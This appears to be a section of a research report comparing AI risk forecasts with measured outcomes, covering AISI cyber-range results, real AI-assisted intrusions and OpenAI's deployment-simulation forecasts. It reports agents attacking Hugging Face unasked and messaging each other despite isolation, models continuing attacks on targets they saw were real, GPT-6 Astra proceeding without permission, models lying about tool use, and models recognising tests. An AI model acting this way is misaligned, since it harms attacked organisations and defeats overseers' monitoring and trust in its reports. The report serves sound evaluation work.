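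This evidence comes from very few cases. Only the Active Site and METR trials compare numerical forecasts with a randomised measurement of practical help, and they involved 153 novices and 16 developers using models from the first half of 2025. Surprising results attract more attention than accurate forecasts, so the known cases probably exaggerate how wrong forecasts usually are. Test designers prefer problems that current models can't solve, which leaves scores more room to rise than to fall. The 421 respondents came mostly from one newsletter and its social media followers, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. None of the forecasts with a measured outcome concerned actual harm, so planners can't use them to calculate how much to discount predictions of attacks.

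## Simulated cyberattacks and attacks on real systems

Evaluators can compare test results with real harm more directly for cyberattacks than for biological attacks. They can let a model attack an entire simulated network without hurting anyone, and companies and governments publish reports on some real break-ins.

Evaluators call such a simulated network a *cyber range*. The agent gets a goal, such as taking over the network, and must find and carry out every step itself. This makes the exercise much closer to a real attack than a capture-the-flag challenge, a puzzle that tests one hacking skill at a time.

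AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company network with about 20 computers. The agent starts with access to the network but no passwords, and a complete takeover takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish them.

### Three successes, then six

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

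In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results of 6 out of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 out of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's earlier result for GPT-5.5 was 2 out of 10, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

The two versions of Mythos Preview could easily have the same success rate, even though one succeeded in three of ten runs and the other in six. If the nine successes had been distributed at random among the twenty runs, one of the versions would have had at least six of them 37% of the time.

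Results from a second range add to the evidence that the newer version is better. It finished Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. If the two versions were equally good, a combined lead this large on the two ranges would occur about 7% of the time. The older version got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office systems, so its failure is little evidence that it couldn't attack industrial equipment.

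Small improvements in an agent's success rate on each step can greatly increase how often it finishes a long attack, because the attack can fail at any step. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an agent would need a 96.3% success rate on each to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time.

AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, although Mythos Preview was still making progress. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens had improved results on AISI's ranges by up to 59%. It therefore treats range results as a minimum. This is true of what a model can do on that range, but its success rate against real companies could still be lower.

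Success in a simulated attack may not carry over to a real company, mainly because real companies have defenders. The simulated network in The Last Ones had none, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

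Defenders could matter much more than the difference between three and six successes. Suppose they have a 2% chance of stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps. The attack would then get past them 52% of the time, and a 60% success rate on the range would fall to 31%. With a 10% chance at each step, the success rate would fall to 2%. Both figures assume that the agent behaves as it did on the range, but an agent with a reason to avoid alarms might be more careful.

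### A harder range

AISI has since built harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, imitates a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate on this network as low as 74%.

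Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several conditions that made the attack easier. OpenAI's safeguards were off, the network had automatic protection but nobody to respond to an attack, and one standard Windows protection was disabled for technical reasons. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside.

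Other conditions may have made the simulated attack harder. The range had no staff for an attacker to deceive and none of the neglected old systems that real companies accumulate. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the range may be more secure than many real networks. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own. But he did not consider the result proof that they could reliably defeat any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

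The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". It is reasonable to treat the results as a lower bound on the models' capability, but not on their success against defenders who respond.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, suggests that the ability to avoid detection has improved much less than the ability to attack networks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on short simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on evasion the two models scored 52% and 51%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But OpenAI had rated the model Critical, a level that its *Path to Astra* defines by the ability to attack hardened systems without human help. Irregular and OpenAI may use different standards of "hardened".

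These tests measure models working alone. To measure how much models help people, AISI commissioned a randomised trial from the research organisation RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 157 participants attempted three complete attack sequences, half of them with AI. Almost nobody finished the harder sequences, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants, but most of the trial's estimates for complete attacks were not statistically significant.

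The models also refused some requests from half of the participants with AI, which a model without safeguards would not do. The trial ended in January 2026 and used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Three months later, Mythos Preview could finish a long simulated attack by itself, so the trial probably understates what a novice could achieve with a current model that doesn't refuse.

### The dispute over Mythos

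Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a leap in finding unknown flaws in software and writing *exploits*, code that takes advantage of such flaws. It limited access to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, arguing that GPT-5.5 was equally good on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe had followed its release.

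Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and finds stronger support for the claim about exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into an index. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing participants received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

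Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which did perform about as well as GPT-5.5. Several of the tests were also so easy for both models that they could hardly show a difference, but newer tests did show one.

AISI's cyber ranges and two public sets of real software flaws provide independent support for the claim about exploits. However, one of the tests that contributed most to the jump was Anthropic's own, and the intervals for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 overlap. The evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend is therefore stronger than the evidence on how far it was ahead of GPT-5.5.

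Whether a result counts as a leap also depends on the previous trend. *The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the latest models as in line with long-term progress, but its example is a forecast of programming scores, which is weak evidence about hacking. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend, but AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a new trend.

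The claim about finding flaws has less independent support. Among 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. It is unclear how much of this increase is due to the new model, because Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in computing credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

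The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. This only partly rebuts Anthropic's claims, because recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it in a large program. Curl, a widely used piece of software that other AI tools had already searched, provided a better test. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. However, curl is only one project, and it had been checked unusually well.

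Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. Its advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. A direct test would be to give old and new models the same code and budget and compare how many confirmed flaws each finds.

### Attacks on real organisations

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on organisations. According to IAPS, 80% to 90% of the operation was automated. Anthropic said that the group had targeted about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases, but didn't give an exact count. If the group succeeded in two to five cases, its success rate was between 7% and 17%.

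The campaign shows that even a 2025 model could do most of the work in real intrusions. But the 80% to 90% figure is the model's share of that work, so a planner can't use it as a success rate. It doesn't measure uplift either, because a state's hackers might have broken into the same organisations without AI. Automation clearly let them attack more targets with the same staff.

IAPS also describes a single attacker who reportedly used AI against nine Mexican government bodies in early 2026. In less than two months, the attacker stole hundreds of millions of citizens' records. This case shows how much damage one person with AI can do, but calculating a success rate would require a count of the targets that resisted.

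The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is better evidence about autonomous attacks. The agents' ability to break in carried over to a real target, but according to Mint, Hugging Face had detected and contained the breach days before OpenAI knew about it.

METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It also found that agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, so the attack counts as one breach rather than 700 independent successes. To estimate how often such attacks succeed, an evaluator would also need to know how many other agents tried to break into real systems and failed.

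Nobody asked the models to attack, so the attack shows propensity as well as capability. But OpenAI was testing the models' maximum cyber ability, and ordinary users give a model much less reason to hack anything. The breach therefore doesn't show how often the same models would attack someone during office work.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude models had reached real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access but had accidentally given it to them. One model took data from a real company's database, and another produced malicious software that ended up running at a real security firm.

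These cases show that transfer can happen by accident, but they are weaker evidence of a propensity to attack without permission, because the models had been instructed to attack and told that everything was simulated. Two models continued after noticing signs that the target was real, which does count against them. The third stopped once it concluded that the target was real, but a single case can't show that it would reliably stop.

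Counts of complete test runs give a better idea of frequency. In August 2026 AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8% of runs (95% interval roughly 4% to 15%). Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs would overstate this share at 16%, because it would count some runs more than once.

Even a carefully counted rate depends on the situations the evaluators created. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, describes outside evaluations in which the model created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on volunteer programmers. The model sometimes asked for permission and then continued without receiving it. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack of this kind in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the newer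 model is more inclined to make such attacks, although part of the difference may be greater skill at completing them. Neither figure predicts how often the attacks would occur in ordinary use, where opportunities for them may be rare.

### More attacks since September 2026

The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. One suspected case disrupted services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in November. The European Commission had to temporarily shut down several applications after an attack first detected on 22 October, according to ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026).

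Attackers broke into a Canadian government system for export permits. The breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says*.

The evidence that AI made these attacks possible varies. The EU's cybersecurity service reportedly detected ARTEX, a publicly available tool that uses language models to run attacks largely on its own (Help Net Security, *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack*, 2026). Canada has said only that its attackers appear to have used AI. The British government had not named the tools or methods used in the attack on its department.

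The NCSC found that the attackers exploited known weaknesses and that the AI tools gave them no abilities ordinary attackers lacked. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A risk estimate that assumes a fixed number of attempts would therefore miss much of the added harm.

Computing costs will hardly limit the number of attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168, so a hundred similar attempts would cost about $17,000. Attackers would also have to pay to gain initial access to each network, which the setup error on Zero Energy made easier, and to evade OpenAI's safeguards.

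### When a feared harm doesn't occur

The sceptics' remark about GPT-5.5 raises the more general problem of how to interpret the absence of a catastrophe. People may have overestimated the danger, but attackers may also have lacked access to the model, defenders may have stopped them, or the harm may take longer to occur.

The number of attackers who could use the model affects how much a period without disasters should reassure a planner. Suppose a planner gives equal weight to two estimates, one disaster a month and one every ten months. If disasters occur independently, the probability of two months without one is 14% under the high estimate and 82% under the low one. After two such months, the planner should lower the weight of the high estimate from 50% to 14%.

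Both estimates assume that attackers have the model. If the planner thinks there is an 80% chance that restrictions have kept the model from every attacker, the probability of two quiet months is 83% under the high estimate and 96% under the low one. The planner learns almost nothing from the quiet period, because the weight of the high estimate falls only to 46%.

Mythos Preview is close to this second case, because Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. GPT-5.5 had a wider release, so it is a better test of the sceptics' argument, though its safeguards may have prevented some attacks.

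Defensive work may also have prevented some harm. Organisations in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find flaws before attackers did. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several models to search a test copy of its research platform for flaws. The models found a previously unknown fault that would have let an attacker impersonate other users, and AISI fixed it.

Finding a software flaw does not make a system safer until its operators install a patch. IAPS cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations with industrial equipment installed patches at least once a month. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how much safer real systems have become.

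A delay is plausible because open models, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards, lag behind the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months. If the lag stays the same, open models should match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

The rise in attacks since September fits that timing, but the connection is weak. AISI warned that open models might not repeat the latest jumps so quickly, and the familiar but faster attacks the NCSC describes don't require a model as good as Mythos Preview. It is too early to tell for GPT-6 Astra; Haigh expects open models with similar cyber ability during 2027.

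Each explanation predicts something different:

| Why the harm did not occur | What records would show |
|---|---|
| The danger was overestimated | Many attackers used the model without safeguards, but succeeded no more often than attackers without it |
| Attackers lacked access | Few attacks used the model, safeguards blocked many requests, and attacks rose when a similar open model appeared |
| Defenders stopped the attacks | Many attacks began, but failed much more often against organisations with good defences |
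| The harm takes longer | Attacks and successes kept rising as attackers gained access and learned to use the model |

More than one explanation can be true at once. An overestimated danger is especially easy to confuse with a successful defence, because attacks fail in both cases. To tell them apart, analysts need to compare similar organisations with different defences, ideally ones that installed a patch at different times for reasons unrelated to their risk. If attacks fail everywhere, the danger was probably overestimated, but if they fail only at the protected organisations, that suggests the defences worked.

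The available records don't allow this yet. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. It gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 as nationally significant. These totals stop just before the reported rise in AI-assisted attacks, and they exclude unnoticed and unreported attempts.

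A more useful record would include failed attacks as well as successful ones. For each attack, it would list the date, the kind of target, the target's defences, the damage, and the AI model involved, if investigators can identify it. Developers would have to add how many people had access to each model and how many harmful requests their safeguards blocked. IAPS proposes a US Bureau of Cyber Statistics to measure trends in incidents, and Aguirre and colleagues recommend a shared database that links misuse of AI models to attacks.

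## Predicted and observed failure rates in deployed models

Nobody has a complete record of AI-assisted attacks, but developers have records of many ordinary conversations with their models. Before releasing a new model, they can predict how often it will misbehave in such conversations, and a few weeks later they can count how often it did. Most of this misbehaviour is far less serious than a cyberattack (a typical example is a chatbot claiming to have looked something up when it hasn't), but it happens often enough to show whether a prediction was right.

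### Tests built from known failures

OpenAI tests new models on "challenging prompts" taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The results show whether a new model still has an old weakness, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives both rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model failed 21% of the challenging prompts on harassment, but only 63 of every 100,000 replies in ordinary use contained harassment. Using the test result to estimate the rate in ordinary use would therefore have given a figure about 330 times too high. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.5 Instant*, a report on the model's safety tests, says that error rates on these prompts "are not representative of average production traffic".

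Dividing every test score by 330 wouldn't help, because the ratio was about 60 for sexual content and can also change from one model to the next. Suppose a model fails in 100 of a million conversations. In 50 of these it would fail every time. The other 50 failures happened by chance, among 5,000 conversations in which it fails 1% of the time. If an evaluator turns the 100 failures into a test, the same model will fail only about 50 of them when it is run again. The model seems to have improved but hasn't changed, an effect called regression to the mean.

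Suppose a new model fixes the 50 certain failures but always fails in 150 conversations that the old model handled well. It will most likely pass all 100 test prompts, but in ordinary use it will fail about 200 times in a million conversations, twice as often as the old model.

Changes in test scores have both overstated and understated how much deployed models improved in ordinary use. GPT-5.2 failed 7.7% of the challenging prompts on non-violent crime and GPT-5.4 failed none, but the failure rate in ordinary use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on the prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in ordinary use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000.

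### How OpenAI simulates a release

A random sample of ordinary conversations avoids this selection. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, use one for a method they call *deployment simulation*:

1. They pick messages at random from users' recent conversations with the current model and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
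3. An automated audit searches the new replies for types of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. An AI grader with fixed instructions counts each type of misbehaviour. The share of replies that contain it is the forecast, which the researchers then freeze.
5. After the release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty. The sample excluded business customers, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and software that calls the models directly. The rates therefore describe ordinary chat, and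 an attacker might well prefer one of the excluded routes.

The researchers scored forecasts for three releases, leaving out GPT-5 because they had no earlier conversations to base a forecast on. They fixed the forecasts before seeing the outcome only for GPT-5.4. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered a new set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The real conversations came from the second and third weeks after the release.

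### How accurate the forecasts were

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a type of misbehaviour will become more or less common. In the categories that both methods covered, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the right direction for 84% of changes this large.

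The simulation's lead over the older test, which uses challenging prompts, is less secure than the percentages suggest. The simulation was right and the older test wrong in five cases, three of which concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the challenging prompts on that subject, so the older test predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 cases and the older test in 7. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the older test 9 times.

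Williams and colleagues also compared predicted and observed rates across 60 forecasts, 20 for each release. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the observed rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some types of misbehaviour are always about a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a "no change" forecast, which assumes the same rates as for GPT-5.2. The median error of the "no change" forecast was also a factor of about 1.5.

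Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat "no change", but the GPT-5.4 results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average by their main measure, which is based on the probability each forecast assigned to the observed count. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A planner can't use this difference because nobody knows before the release which rates will change.

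The simulation's estimates were closer to the observed failure rates than those of the older test, which used challenging prompts, in 6 of 9 categories, and its average advantage was just statistically significant (p = 0.047). The researchers do not count this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the older test's estimates after seeing the outcomes.

The table shows some of the forecasts, as cases per 100,000 replies.

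| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation's most accurate forecast was for lying about tools, which it correctly predicted would triple. Its least accurate was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall sharply, but it tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast rate.

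Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. This is a reason not to assume that these forecasts err on the high side, though five cases are too few to establish a general bias.

The audit for new types of misbehaviour has succeeded once, when researchers applied it to a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and it found calculator hacking, which first appeared in that model. This test was done in hindsight, and calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1. In about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, the audit found nothing new. New types of misalignment that occur in more than roughly 3 in 100,000 replies are therefore unlikely, provided the audit never misses a type that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

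### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users' conversations change after the release, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations again. If "replay" is the rate of misbehaviour in those new answers, then

forecast ÷ observed = (forecast ÷ replay) × (replay ÷ observed).

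The first factor on the right measures the effect of different conversations, and the second measures faults in the simulation. The two can partly cancel. The largest errors came mainly from the second factor. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the real product's. They have since fixed this, but only forecasts for later releases can show how much the fix helps.

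Changes in the conversations mattered less but were not negligible. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of that variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been a better choice.

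Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and networks that change. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage the forecast is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the response to each of the agent's commands, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given one real and one simulated run and asked to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. When the second model could consult the original run, a copy of the code, past responses to similar commands and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

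OpenAI has since used the method on GPT-6 Astra. In more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the analyst firm Futurum. AISI, however, found that Astra completed unrequested supply-chain attacks far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings can both be true because OpenAI's staff rarely give a model an opportunity like the one AISI created. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

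OpenAI also supplied the data, made the forecasts and graded its own models, using graders built on GPT-5 Thinking. Using the same grader before and after a release makes the comparison fair, but the comparison can't reveal mistakes the grader makes both times. If the grader misses half of all failures, a forecast of 20 per 100,000 could match the observed rate exactly when the true rate is 40. For several types of dishonesty, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, so it would miss more cases if future models concealed their intentions there.

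Outsiders can't repeat the study because the conversations are private. The closest substitute is WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues used it in place of recent conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Predictions based on WildChat still identified which of two models would misbehave more 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

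Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found much larger prediction errors for misbehaviour linked to tools and longer tasks, both of which are rare in WildChat, a public chat dataset. They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. An OpenAI model did the grading, and they concede that this grader may have favoured OpenAI's other models.

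### When a model recognises a test

Even a well-chosen set of prompts gives a wrong rate if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model deceives its users in 2% of cases when it believes they are real and in 0.2% when it suspects a test. If it recognises a share a of the test cases, the recorded rate is

a × 0.2% + (1 − a) × 2%.

When a is 27%, the recorded rate is 1.5%, slightly below the 2% rate in real use. When a is 100%, the recorded rate is 0.2%, a tenth of the real rate. A test can also overstate a model's propensity to attack, because a model that believes a hacking exercise is harmless may attack more freely than it would attack a real company.

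According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some tests of their behaviour. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this awareness in GPT-5.2 during real conversations, simulated conversations and several ordinary tests. The figures below come from an earlier version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The scheming tests check whether a model will secretly work against the people it serves, and SWE-Bench is a set of programming tasks.

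| Share of cases | Real use | Simulation | Scheming tests | SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 labels the record a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of the model's alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning considers how others will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 29.1% |

The first row exaggerates the problem. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the whole record afterwards and had to answer a direct question, so this row shows that a model can recognise a test but doesn't establish that it noticed one while working. The copy relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The other rows are better evidence of what the model was considering as it acted, though they miss anything it left out of its reasoning. Thoughts about being tested were more likely to influence the model's decisions in the scheming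 and similar tests than in simulated conversations.

By all three measures, the simulated conversations were close to real use. But GPT-5.2 was answering conversations it had already taken part in, so the comparison doesn't show whether a new model would notice that an older one had written the earlier replies.

A reader of an Alignment Forum post on *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* asked whether models suspect a test mainly in the situations that matter for safety. The averages can't show whether they do, because such situations may be too rare to affect them much. If one conversation in a thousand contained a dangerous request and the model suspected a test in every one of those, the 5% in the first row would change by at most 0.1 percentage points.

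### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Deployment simulation can only count failures that occur in the sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that a small test doesn't contain at all. They use the fact that a model's replies vary. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times may still produce a dangerous answer the next time. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted output its *elicitation probability*, p, and extrapolate from the highest values of p in the test:

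1. They measure p for each of several hundred test queries, either by sampling many replies or, for one specific sentence, by reading its probability directly from the model.
2. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
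4. In a deployment with n queries, the worst one should be at about the level that a share 1/n exceeds. Setting S = 1/n gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and converting back gives p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The last two formulas combine into

−log p(n) = K × n^(1/a), with K = exp(b/a).

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −log p by the same factor, which is less than one. Suppose the worst query in a hundred works one time in a million, and the worst in a thousand works one time in 10,000. Then −log p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 4.1, so the worst query in 100,000 works 1.7% of the time, and the worst in a million works 6.5% of the time. We would thus predict, from a test in which every query looked almost harmless, that someone will find one that works fairly often.

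Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of failure rates on 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, all of which newer models have long surpassed. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the failure rate of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

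The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than tenfold must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the forecasts from the top ten, which therefore overstated the risk more often.

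They also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries succeeds when each gets a single reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance that at least one query succeeds can be high even if no single query works often. Predictions based on 1,000 test queries were off by an average factor of about 20 for deployments of up to 500,000 queries.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, which is a poor measure of whether a model gives useful instructions. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole replies and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time. Checking whole replies is closer to what an attacker cares about, but a reply can contain the key term and still be of little help in building a weapon.

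The predictions depend on the straight line continuing beyond the test. Extreme-value theory gives some support for this, since the highest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns, and one of them, the Gumbel distribution, produces such a line. But a few hundred queries may not reach the part of the distribution where the pattern holds. If one query in 100,000 uses a trick that none of the test queries resembles, the line will not account for it. Singh and Singh's result on repeated attempts raises a similar problem, because different distributions can look identical in a small sample but diverge in a larger one.

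Errors in the slope also distort the forecast more the further it extrapolates. In the example, −log p fell to two thirds of its value with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. If the true factor were 0.75, the worst query in a million would work 2% of the time, and if it were 0.6, 14% of the time. Jones and colleagues argue that a forecast for billions of queries needs only a little more extrapolation on the graph, but they checked individual queries only up to 90,000. They also assume that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones, which is false if attackers learn from failed attempts.

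### Why catastrophes can't be checked in the same way

Deployment data can quickly show how often common failures occur. At the observed rate of calculator hacking, the 700,000 conversations from two weeks of GPT-5.4's use would contain about 250 cases, enough to measure the rate to within roughly 13%. OpenAI puts the limit of its method at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

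Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. If 0.1% of conversations are risky and the model fails in 2% of those and 0.001% of the rest, the overall rate is

0.001 × 2% + 0.999 × 0.001% ≈ 0.003%.

This lets evaluators estimate a rate from deliberately difficult prompts, because they know what share of real conversations each group represents. The correction fails if a new ability leads users to make requests that did not appear in earlier conversations.

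Forecasts of catastrophic misuse can't be checked in the same way, even with more data. A grader can see that a model gave dangerous instructions, but not whether the user followed them, and an attack might come a year later. A year without a catastrophe therefore doesn't show that a forecast was too high. A good record of forecasting common failures also doesn't show that forecasts of rare misuse are accurate, because most users who receive an invented fact weren't trying to get one, while someone planning an attack keeps changing the request until the model complies.

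## Correcting an estimate and deciding on safeguards

A planner has to base an estimate on test results, corrected as well as possible, because they can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether it was right. They also have to decide on safeguards while much of the estimate is still guesswork.

### One estimate from start to finish

This example uses the copied network again, and all its inputs are invented. An evaluator runs each of ten configurations of a model ten times, and the best configuration steals the file in 6 of its 10 runs.

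1. *Remove false successes.* The evaluator reads the logs of all hundred runs. In one of the six successes, the agent had taken the file from a folder that belonged to the grader, so the count falls to 5 out of 10. The corrected average for all ten configurations is 30%.
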